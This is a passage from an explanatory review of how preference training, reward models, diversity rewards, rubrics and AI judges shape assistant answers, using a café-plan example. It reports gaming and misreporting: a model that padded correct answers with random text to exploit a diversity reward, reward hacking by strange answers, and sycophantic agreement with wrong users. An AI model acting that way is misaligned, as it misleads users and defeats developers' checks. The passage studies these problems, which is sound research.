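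The test relies on informed preferences, one of the possible targets that Gabriel distinguishes. Two others, stated wishes and well-being, can give different results. The café user asks for a plan to leave the job, so an assistant that follows stated wishes exactly writes the plan. An assistant that aims at informed preferences explains the problem with the rent, because the user would probably want to know. If the user already knows about the rent and accepts the risk, stated wishes and informed preferences both favor helping, but an assistant that aims at well-being might still try to talk the user out of the plan.

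The charge of paternalism is most serious when a developer discounts users' votes in the name of their well-being, because the developer then puts its own judgment in place of theirs. People have a claim to run their own lives, they usually know their circumstances better than an AI company does, and they disagree about what a good life is. The charge is much weaker against telling the user about the rent, because the user still makes the decision. But relying on informed preferences carries some of the same risk, because somebody has to decide what the user would want with better information, and that person can easily mistake their own opinion for the user's.

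Anderson and colleagues argue that companies should offer at least one mode that aims at long-term well-being. They try to avoid paternalism by making this mode opt-in. Users could also choose the assistant's role, from a "concierge" that does what they ask to a "coach" that challenges them. The assistant would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule them. Anderson and colleagues cite research showing that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance, so the reasons for restraint are practical as well as moral.

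Choosing a coach also changes what the user expects. A user who has asked for criticism is less likely to rate an answer lower for including it, so expectation and benefit should conflict less often. But the people who most need to hear an objection may never turn the mode on. The mode also does little by itself for anyone else the advice affects, such as the café user's family. Anderson and colleagues would add separate limits on harm to others.

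*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning an assistant with standards suited to its social role instead of with preferences. The people affected would have to agree on these standards. A good financial adviser, for example, mentions the rent even if the client didn't ask, and then lets the client decide. Such a standard doesn't require a complete theory of the client's well-being. However, a general-purpose assistant may be an adviser, a tutor and a friend in the same conversation, and these roles call for different amounts of criticism.

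Companies' published rules for their models combine several of these targets. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the assistant to point out briefly when a conversation may not serve the user's long-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks it to consider users' immediate wishes, deeper goals, autonomy and long-term well-being. The constitution treats flattery as corrosive and paternalism as disrespectful. Under both documents, the assistant would warn the café user and then help with the plan if the user still wants it.

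A developer can give raters rules like these, but the raters still have to guess what a particular user knows and wants. A vote for an answer that plans the café user's move could be correct if the user had already seen the accounts and accepted the risk, but otherwise it is one of the six mistakes.

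## Correcting preference training for predictability

A developer who can't tell which labels are mistakes can still try to make the mistakes rarer or limit their effect on the assistant.

### Who labels, and how much each label counts

One way to reduce the preference for agreement is to have a rater with no stake in the café judge the café pair. The evidence that this would work is mixed. In the comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Community Alignment annotators barely favored agreement, but HH-RLHF crowdworkers, who also had no stake in the answers, favored it about as much as Chatbot Arena voters did.

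A stronger measure is to delete the user's opinion from the prompt before the rater reads it. The rater would see the savings, the sales and the rent, but not that the user already likes the plan, so the rater could not reward an answer for agreeing. But the shortened prompt may also hide whether the user already knows the risk and accepts it.

Reweighting keeps the labels but changes how much each one counts in the reward model's loss. In the earlier example with 90 true claims and 10 false ones, a reward model that couldn't tell them apart learned to score agreement 2.2 points higher on every claim. If the developer counts each label on a false claim nine times, the true and false claims have equal total weight, and the best-fitting advantage for agreement falls to zero. This makes the estimate less precise, because ten labels now carry half of the total weight, and the 100 labels are only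 about as informative as 36 equally weighted ones.

Giving extra weight to labels on false claims works only if raters judge those claims correctly. Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement most when the user's claim was invalid and concerned morals or other people, so extra weight on those labels would raise the reward for agreement. The developer would have to relabel or discard them instead. Someone must also decide which claims are valid, and a prompt often gives too little information about the user's life to tell. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted labels this way but did not train a model on them, so their figures can't show how much reweighting would change an assistant.

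### Counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favor jargon and vagueness far more than people do, and tried to correct this by adding new pairs to the training data, a method they call counterfactual data augmentation. For jargon, for example, they took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer contained any, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add jargon and change nothing else. Each new training pair set the original winner against the rewritten loser. The researchers made between 500 and 1,000 such rewrites for each of five features and used them to fine-tune four reward models.

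The rejected answer and its rewrite are meant to differ only in jargon, but the reward model compares the rewrite with the winner, which is also the better answer, and never with the original rejected answer. From the new pairs it can learn that jargon appears in the losing answer, so it starts to score jargon lower.

On average, the reward models had disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of test pairs, and after the extra training they disagreed on 32.5 percent. The gap between how often they and people chose the version with the feature halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The averages hide large differences between features:

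| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% margin for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Vagueness and jargon account for all of the average improvement, and they are the only features whose improvement is larger than its margin of error. After training, the reward models chose every feature less often, whether or not people liked it. This change helped with jargon, which people dislike, and probably hurt with lists, which people chose about as often as the reward models did.

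The result for agreement is harder to judge. Even before the extra training, the reward models chose the agreeable version less often than people did, and the training moved them further from the human majority. Bharadwaj and colleagues count this as overcorrection, but a reward model that favors flattery less than its raters do may serve users better. Because the method uses human preferences as its standard, it can remove a bias that the reward model has and people don't, but it can't identify a preference that people would be better off without.

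When the researchers combined rewrites for length, jargon and vagueness, one round of training reduced the reward models' preference for all three. The models then chose the jargon version about 23 percent of the time, down from 47.5 percent and close to the human rate of 21 percent. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9 percent. Part of the gain may not carry over to ordinary text, because GPT-4o wrote both the training rewrites and the test pairs, following the same instructions for adding each feature. The reward models may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's way of adding jargon. The researchers also did not train an assistant on these reward models.

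### Subtracting typicality from the reward

A developer must name a feature before GPT-4o can add it to an answer, and familiarity is harder to add or remove by rewriting than a list is. The formula for typicality bias suggests a more direct correction. If the reward contains α · log π_ref(y | x), the developer can estimate α and subtract that term:

r_corrected = r − α̂ · log π_ref(y | x)

where α̂ is the estimate. At the exact optimum of training, the exponent on the base model's probabilities becomes

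γ = 1 + (α − α̂) / β

A perfect estimate of α gives γ = 1, so training no longer widens the gap between common and rare answers of equal quality. An overestimate shifts probability toward rare answers. For example, the base model tells the four equally funny coffee jokes 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the time. If β is 0.1 and α̂ is too high by 0.2, γ is −1 and the assistant tells them 12, 16, 24 and 48 percent of the time, so the rarest joke becomes the most common. In real training the rarest text is often gibberish, and only the quality part of the reward would discourage it.

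The HelpSteer estimates are a poor basis for such a sensitive correction. They are per-token figures, and they may partly reflect raters' dislike of garbled sentences. Subtracting that part would reduce the penalty for garbled sentences.

It is unclear whether anyone has trained an assistant with exactly this correction. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the formula, looked for a remedy outside training. A related method by He, Fried and Welleck gives extra reward to answers that are improbable under the model being trained, rather than under the base model. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used it as a baseline in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. On general requests, it did slightly better than ordinary training in both quality and variety. On school mathematics problems, the share of four-word sequences that were distinct across ten answers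 rose from 0.32 to 0.86, but the chance that at least one of the ten was correct fell from 87.9 to 80.4 percent. More variety should have raised that chance, so many of the new answers were evidently different because they were wrong.

### Rewarding variety

A developer can draw several answers to the same prompt and reward the group for differing from one another, instead of penalizing probable answers one at a time. Chen and colleagues turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measure the volume that the vectors span. For two answers whose vectors have length 1 and similarity s, the squared volume is 1 − s², which is 0.19 when s is 0.9 and 0.75 when s is 0.5. Training maximizes the answers' reward scores plus a weighted logarithm of a smoothed version of this volume.

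In a small demonstration, each model was asked 100 times for a city to visit. A model trained on reward alone recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. When the average distance between answers was rewarded, New Orleans and Asheville received 85 of the 100 recommendations, because two distant clusters are enough to make the average large. Rewarding the volume produced 11 cities, with Budapest recommended most often, 45 times.

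A model can exploit a diversity term in its reward, as Chen and colleagues observed in training on mathematics. They first scored quality only by whether the answer was correct, and the model learned to solve the problem and then append random or irrelevant text. This text made the group of responses look diverse and couldn't lower the quality score once the answer was right. The researchers fixed this by using a reward model that scores the whole text, but that brings back a learned model of preferences, along with whatever tastes are reflected in its labels.

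Even with the reward model, a heavier emphasis on diversity could make the answers much worse. When the researchers weakened the smoothing that limits the diversity term, the reward model's score for the best of ten answers to general requests fell from 8.74 to 6.38.

Other methods combine quality and diversity so that diversity counts for little in a bad answer. Suppose nonsense scores 0.1 for quality and 1.0 for diversity, while a sound answer scores 0.8 and 0.25. Adding the scores ranks the nonsense higher, 1.1 to 1.05, but multiplying them ranks the sound answer higher, 0.2 to 0.1. A gate is stricter, since an answer below a set quality threshold gets no credit for diversity.

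*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tests MoDA, a method that rewards varied answers only if they meet a quality threshold. MoDA puts a line such as "You are role 3" in the system prompt and draws six answers to each request, one for each role. An answer whose reward-model score passes the threshold earns a bonus based on how much it differs from the most similar of the other five. The threshold depends on how well the starting model answers the same request, and separate penalties discourage padding and switching languages. Without a role number, the model answers normally.

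When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades before training and 40 after. With thinking mode off, its average diversity score across four sets of open-ended tasks rose from 0.164 to 0.419. Rewarding only diversity raised diversity further, but the model's accuracy in its roles collapsed.

The gate did not always protect quality. With thinking off, quality rose on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended requests, and fell slightly on two tests of scientific ideas. With thinking on, diversity on NoveltyBench tripled, but the quality score dropped from 4.90 to 3.39. The paper's main chart looks more favorable because it plots the diversity of open-ended answers against accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, such as school mathematics. Good benchmark scores are evidence that training for variety left the model's other abilities intact, but they don't measure the quality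 of the varied answers.

A gate also depends on the reward model's quality scores. In the first section's example, the reward model scored the café congratulation 1.5 and the warning 0.5. With a threshold of 1, training would give a diversity bonus to six different congratulations but not to the warning.

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, compared two rewards that multiply quality by diversity. One measures diversity by the distance between answers. The other, DARLING, sorts answers into groups with the same meaning and pays more for an answer in a small group. The researchers also tested their own method, which leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second model to write it a short hint for each request. They argue that rewarding a novel answer directly makes that answer more common, and so less novel. All the methods used Qwen3-8B, which wrote 64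 answers to each of 100 requests:

| Training | Diversity (0 to 100) | Quality (0 to 100) | Distinct answers out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 90.5 | 18.1 |
| Quality × distance | 26.0 | 87.5 | 37.1 |
| Quality × rarity of meaning (DARLING) | 11.7 | 93.6 | 20.5 |
| Trained hints | 31.2 | 88.2 | 39.5 |

Multiplication did not remove the trade-off between quality and diversity. The first reward doubled diversity but somewhat reduced quality, while DARLING improved quality but barely increased diversity. When Albalak and colleagues also rewarded answers for differing from the starting model's, quality under the first reward fell to 77.3 and the number of distinct answers to 33.4. DARLING's results also vary between papers. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, it raised average diversity from 0.164 to 0.229 or 0.312, depending on the training prompts.

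The hints produced the most variety for a modest loss of quality, and they also worked with models that weren't involved in the training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of distinct answers out of 64 rose from 2.8 to 28.5. Each answer requires an extra model call. An AI judge scored all these answers for quality on six standard criteria, including surprise, so the quality score already includes some credit for being unusual.

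### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, needs no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke.

They reason that a model with narrowed output gives the most typical response to any prompt, but that what is typical depends on the request. A request for one joke gets a particular joke, while a request for a set of jokes with probabilities gets a range of jokes that should resemble the distribution the base model learned. In one test, a model asked to name a US state mostly gave California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for all the states, their averages over ten trials were close to how often each state appears in a large public collection of training text.

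In creative writing, the method's outputs were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, and it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. More capable models gained more. The method produces longer outputs. Quality also falls if the prompt asks for too many answers at once, so Zhang and colleagues spread large numbers of answers over several calls.

These gains mean that much of the variety survives preference training and a prompt can bring it out. They don't confirm that typicality bias caused the narrowing, because the same prompt could work whatever the cause. The method also doesn't change the labels, the reward or the model's weights. A user who asks for one joke still gets the usual one, and any bias toward typical jokes in the reward model remains. If a developer collects votes on the five jokes and raters pick the familiar one, the next round of training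 will reinforce the same preference.

The stated probabilities could mislead users who ask for advice. Someone who hopes to open a café and requests five answers might find a warning among them with a probability of 0.07. That number is the model's estimate of how likely such an answer is to appear, not how likely it is to be right, but the user could easily take it as reassurance that the warning is probably wrong.

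### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

Rewarding unusual answers conflicts with a common defense against reward hacking, where a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data. When it selects the best of hundreds of answers, it often picks a strange one that it has scored too highly. Developers can guard against this by lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers.

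Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a second network. They train it on a model's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. It predicts well for answers like those in its training and badly for others, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The adjusted score is

r_adjusted = r − λ · (prediction error)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The name "caution" reflects its origin in a technique called curiosity, which rewards the same kind of error so that a learning agent will explore.

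They tested the method with Llama 3.2 3B on three sets of reasoning problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each rule picked one of 512:

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Most familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

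On GSM8K, the reward model alone peaked at 79.3 percent, then got worse as the number of answers to choose from grew. Caution prevented most of that decline. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer was the most accurate method, which is a reason not to treat every preference for the typical as a bias.

Format may explain part of the benefit. In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, incorrect, and missing the final line that the instructions required. With caution applied, it ranked 996th.

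The penalty can also cause a correct answer to be rejected because it is unusual. Suppose an unusual correct answer has a score of 1.2 and a prediction error of 1.5, and an ordinary wrong one has a score of 0.9 and an error of 0.2. With λ at 0.6, the adjusted scores are 0.30 and 0.78, so the wrong answer is chosen. Yu and colleagues report overall accuracy, which doesn't show how often this happened. The penalty only partly conflicts with rewarding rare answers, because an answer can be improbable under a base model and still have a low error from the network that predicts the reward model's representation.

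The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF creates less of a conflict because it pulls the assistant toward the starting model's own mix of common and rare answers, not toward the most common ones. A higher β reduces both reward hacking and the extra advantage of typical answers. But it weakens the effect of real quality just as much, so the warning about the rent would get less of a boost for being the better answer.

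### Instructing an AI judge to ignore style

When the rater is an AI judge, a developer can instruct it to ignore an unwanted feature. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied how instructions to ignore citation-like decoration, such as source labels and evidence blocks, affect the judge's other decisions.

When two answers had the same content and only one was decorated, the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 instead chose the decorated answer 85.8 percent of the time on one set of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash each chose it about half the time. In another set, the decorated answer was slightly less specific than the plain one, and GPT-5.5 still chose it in 50.5 percent of comparisons. The strictest of five instructions reduced that rate to zero.

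But strict instructions also made the AI judges miss some real differences between answers. The researchers built 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion but the decorated one left out or weakened a step in the reasoning. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. As the instructions became stricter, the AI judges began to call some of these pairs ties, even before the instructions reached their strictest wording. They still chose correctly at least 93 percent of the time when one answer was plainly wrong. A developer who checked only for the bias and for plain errors would therefore think the correction did no harm.

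Splitting the task into two calls recovered most of the lost detail. In the first, a model removed the decoration from both answers but kept their reasoning, and in the second it compared what was left. The judges then chose the complete answer in 96.5 to 100 percent of cases. This method doubles the number of calls, and the model has to identify which parts of an answer are decoration.

Zhao and colleagues studied evaluation, but the same problem could affect training, because a reward model can't learn from a tie which answer to score higher. In the café case, a judge told to ignore presentation might declare a tie between a warning that calculates the rent's share of sales and one that only describes the rent as high. A reward model trained on such verdicts would be less likely to favor the calculation.

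### Variety and benefit

These diversity experiments measured how much answers differed, and mostly judged quality with reward models, AI judges or benchmark questions. None followed users to find out whether they were better off. Variety is plausibly useful to a novelist who wants ten plots or a scientist who wants ten hypotheses, but less obviously useful to someone who wants one good answer.

In an example from *Forty Shades of Blue*, the request was for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model named six different books, including Michael Connelly's crime novel *The Night Fire*, and four of the six titles contained "Night" or "Midnight". *To Kill a Mockingbird* fits the request better than most of these books, so a reader who asked only once could be worse off with the trained model.

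In the mathematics results of Chen and colleagues, training for diversity raised the chance that at least one of ten answers was correct from 87.9 to 91.2 percent. The chance that a single answer was correct was essentially unchanged, at 76.8 percent before and 76.3 percent after. The extra variety therefore helps only a person or program that can recognize the correct answer among the ten.

Suppose such training made an assistant warn about the rent in 20 percent of its answers to the café question, up from 5 percent. Four out of five users who asked once would still get congratulations instead, and which users got the warning would be a matter of luck. Showing every user several answers would remove the luck, but users would then have to choose among them with the same hopes for the café as before.

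## Rewards based on checks instead of impressions

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so a developer can set the reward without a rater. Suppose a prompt asks for a whole number n for which n² + n + 41 is not prime, or for the reply that there is none. One correct answer is 40, which gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. But most people would expect "there is none" to be right, because the formula gives primes for every n from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61.

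A checking program puts the number from the reply into the formula and looks for a divisor of the result. The reply "40" earns a reward of 1, and a persuasive essay arguing that no such number exists earns 0. A rater who had tested the formula only up to n = 10 might well have preferred the essay.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training on such rewards. It generates several replies to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. If one reply out of eight gives the correct answer, 40, and the other seven answer that there is no such number, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct reply has an advantage of about +2.6, and each wrong one has −0.38.

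The model has to produce a correct reply before training can reinforce it. If all eight replies are wrong, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing. A model that writes "40" once in 100 replies has an 8 percent chance of writing it at least once in a group of eight, and a 47 percent chance in a group of 64. The check also has to cover what matters. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the two easy tests used to check programs did not.

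Rewarding correct answers can also make a model less likely to give in to a user. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) built 1,000 true/false questions, each with a statement of the user's opinion. Before training, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, changed its answer on 23 percent of the test questions when the user's opinion came first. After training with a reward for the correct answer, it did so on 5 percent, and its accuracy when it saw the opinion first rose from 80 to 97 percent. The test had only 100 questions, all with answers that somebody could look up.

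### A surprising result that a program could check

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. In November 2026, Anthropic published results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. The main result is a fast quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Cryptographers had good reason to doubt it, since lattice cryptography relies on lattice problems being hard for quantum computers.

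*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026) reports that the discovery's proofs are machine-checked in Lean, so readers did not have to decide whether they sounded plausible. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper says it means, but that is much easier than finding an error in a long proof.

Checking the proof in Lean could not show what the result means for encryption in use, so a panel of cryptographers assessed that. They concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026) that the algorithm does not break the US standards. The case isn't evidence that training on checked answers led to the discovery, because Lean would accept the same proof from a person or from a model trained only on preferences.

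### Tasks without a check

In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out that verifiable rewards work only where solutions are definite and easy to check. Most advice, writing and judgment don't meet those conditions. A program could confirm that $9,000 is 45 percent of $20,000, but not that the café user should keep the job.

Current models seem to perform better where checks exist. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that, on a new set of tasks with checkable answers, public models complete about half of those that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, from the same month, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met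 Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on these tasks, although the two nearly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

Judging open-ended work is hard for models too. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked them to choose one from each pair. The best model matched experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people.

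These results fit the view that models improve fastest where developers can reward correct answers automatically. But the studies used different tasks and standards, and METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Open-ended work may simply be harder, or people who grade by hand may notice faults that a test suite would miss.

### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric replaces one overall impression with a list of smaller questions. The best-known large example is *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries, and they wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion applies to one conversation and is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the sum of the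 points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

An accountant might write this rubric for the café question:

| Criterion | Points | Warning | Congratulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the rent's share of sales | +5 | Yes | No |
| Advises keeping the job until the rent falls | +4 | Yes | No |
| Gives practical steps in order | +2 | No | Yes |
| Promises success without evidence | −6 | No | Yes |
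| **Score** | | **9/11 = 82%** | **−4/11 = −36%** |

The judge no longer has to know whether the plan is good, because the accountant has already worked out what a good answer contains. But the reward now depends on what the accountant expected. An answer that proposed a small secured loan to the friend instead of a partnership might be better than either of these, but it would get no credit for the idea because no criterion mentions it. A rubric is therefore more likely to miss good but unexpected answers than a proof checker, which accepts any valid proof.

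In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. On HealthBench, their best version scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on an AI judge's single overall grade. Language models wrote the training rubrics with the help of reference answers, while the test used physicians' criteria. The result supports splitting a judgment into parts, but it doesn't show how much it helps to have experts write the rubrics, or whether patients would be better off.

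### Rubrics that reward agreement

The wording of a rubric can bring back the preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started from 3,602 values that AI assistants express in real conversations, such as empathy and supportiveness, and selected 20 that were likely to make an AI judge favor sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasizing it and one emphasizing its opposite.

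The instructions to Claude did not mention sycophancy, but several of the rubrics rewarded it. Under the social harmony rubric, the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Under the supportiveness rubric, answers lost credit for challenging the user's position, so the café warning would have scored badly.

The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each rubric and tested all of them on messages designed to elicit agreement. These are the average rates of inappropriate agreement:

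| Judge's rubric during training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasizes the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasizes the opposite | 36.93% |

The gap between the first and last rows is 2.95 points, but the rubrics that stressed the value raised agreement by only 2 points compared with the neutral judge. The emphasized version produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, and supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when training stopped, so longer training might have widened it further.

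These values are not typical, because the researchers chose them for their likely effect. When they picked 20 values at random, some emphasized rubrics raised agreement and others lowered it. The experiment also used only one small model, and an expert might have written better rubrics than Claude did. Still, the experiment shows that a developer should check what a rubric penalizes as well as which virtue its title names.

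### Do AI judges prefer what is familiar?

A rubric leaves some discretion to the judge, and many developers use AI judges without any rubric. If these judges favor familiar answers more than people do, replacing human raters with them would make the problem worse.

The evidence for such a preference starts with perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had eight models judge pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena voters had compared. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 94.5 percent of the time when they had preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 percent when they had preferred the other model's.

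To find out why, Wataoka and colleagues compared the choices of six open models with the perplexity of the answers, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Most of the models favored answers with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. For most, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. Models may therefore favor their own writing because it is predictable to them. But the researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference, because they could not obtain its perplexities. All eight judges are also long out of date.

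*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) suggests that predictability is only part of the explanation. It examined judges that compare answers in different languages and found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the variation. Even at the same difference in perplexity, a judge was more likely to choose an English answer if its rival was in Chinese.

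Judges can also favor familiar facts. If a user asks for a new ending to a well-known proverb, for example, a judge might choose the answer that gives the usual ending. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) calls this familiar knowledge bias and tests for it with 12 pairs of answers, each shown in both orders. The judge AutoJ chose correctly 20.8 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. GPT-3.5 was right 45.8 percent of the time and GPT-4o 95.8 percent. Twelve pairs is a very small sample, and the researchers built the test partly from cases that had already fooled judges. Still, GPT-4o's score suggests that more capable models can mostly avoid this mistake.

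A larger test, in Roy, Bhatia and Eger's *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), paired correct but unusual pictures with typical but wrong ones. One request was for a pond scene with an animal and a single small branch behind it. The correct picture showed a cockroach and one branch, while the wrong one showed a cat and got the branch wrong. Across 900 such pairs, the majority of human judges chose the correct picture in 82 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the subject. GPT-5 gave it the higher score in only 51 to 56 percent.

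GPT-5's result is hard to interpret because a judge that could not count branches would also be right about half the time, and Roy and colleagues counted equal scores as failures. CLIPScore, an older automatic measure, gives clearer evidence of a pull toward the typical picture because it was right in only 25 to 32 percent of pairs. The researchers trained a small model on 12,000 pairs of the same kind, and it chose the correct picture 91 to 98 percent of the time. Judges can therefore learn to resist this pull, although the training and test pairs came from the same procedure.

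### Preference training and the taste of judges

None of these studies shows where a judge's preference for the familiar comes from. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested whether later training creates it. The researchers used the OLMo 2 and Zephyr models whose stories had become more predictable during imitation training. At each stage of training, they showed the model 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family, asked which was better, and measured how much its choice depended on predictability with length held fixed.

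The judges' preference for the more predictable story barely changed with training. The best estimates put any increase over the base model below one percentage point for every trained model. With only ten story prompts, the data can't rule out an increase of up to 2.7 points for an average pair, or about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. The OLMo 2 base model already leaned slightly toward predictable stories before this training, while Zephyr's estimates, if anything, pointed slightly the other way.

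Training changed other preferences more. Zephyr's preference for longer stories more than doubled, while OLMo 2 moved toward shorter ones. Training also made the word "creative" unusable as a criterion. The researchers asked the models which was more creative, a story or the same words in random order. The base models chose the story 95 and 88 percent of the time. After imitation training, OLMo 2 chose it 47 percent of the time, and Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87 percent of the time. Both still chose the story when asked which was better.

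These models are small, and each pair compared stories from different stages, so an apparent preference for less predictable writing could actually be a preference for writing from later stages. The researchers tried to separate the two by making pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability, but they couldn't. Of the stories they read, three of the eight less predictable ones scored 2 or less out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. A judge that prefers predictable text may often be choosing the story that makes sense, which also complicates the perplexity results of Wataoka and colleagues.

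The behavior of AI judges varies a great deal between models and even between wordings of the question, so it makes sense to test each judge on the task at hand. The evidence does not support a general claim that preference training makes AI judges favor predictable responses.

### Answers more popular than people predict

Developers who take the majority view of several AI judges can still get wrong answers, because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

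Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to find such answers without knowing them in advance:

1. Ask each person for an answer, and for the percentage of people who will give each answer.
2. Calculate each answer's actual share and its average predicted share.
3. Choose the answer whose actual share exceeds its predicted share.

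Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose six people out of ten say yes, and each expects 90 percent of people to say yes. The other four know the capital is Harrisburg but also know the mistake is common, so they expect 70 percent to say yes.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 82% | −22 points |
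| No | 40% | 18% | +22 points |

"No" loses the vote, but it is surprisingly popular, and it is correct.

Prelec and colleagues explain this with two possible worlds. In the real one, 60 percent of people say yes. In a world where Philadelphia really was the capital, 90 percent would. If people know both figures but not which world they live in, they predict that between 60 and 90 percent will say yes. The actual share is 60 percent, so "yes" is less popular than predicted. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem, because people who were wrong about Philadelphia were about as confident as people who were right.

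Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48 percent on state capitals but only 14 percent on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted votes close to an even split. The method can only find answers that the evidence available to the group supports.

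### Training on surprising popularity

Rewarding popular answers can make a model repeat its own majority view. Zhou and colleagues tested a method called TTRL, which draws many answers to a problem and rewards those that match the most common one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on 500 mathematics problems without using the solutions. On the same problems, the chance that a single answer was correct rose from 67.4 to 79.3 percent, but the chance that at least one of 16 was correct fell from 89.6 to 83.2 percent. Where the most common answer was wrong, training made correct answers rarer. Adding a reward for novel reasoning raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 to 93.8 percent.

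Mytsyk and colleagues instead rewarded answers for being more common than predicted. They used the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Prelec published in 2004. The main part of the score is

log(actual share of the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean, which gives low predictions more influence. In the Philadelphia example, each "no" scores +0.95 and each "yes" scores −0.30. A second part rewards accurate predictions.

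For each true/false question, SmolLM3 wrote 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". The responses stood in for these people, so training did not need the correct answers. The share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23 to 4 percent, about the same as with the reward for correctness.

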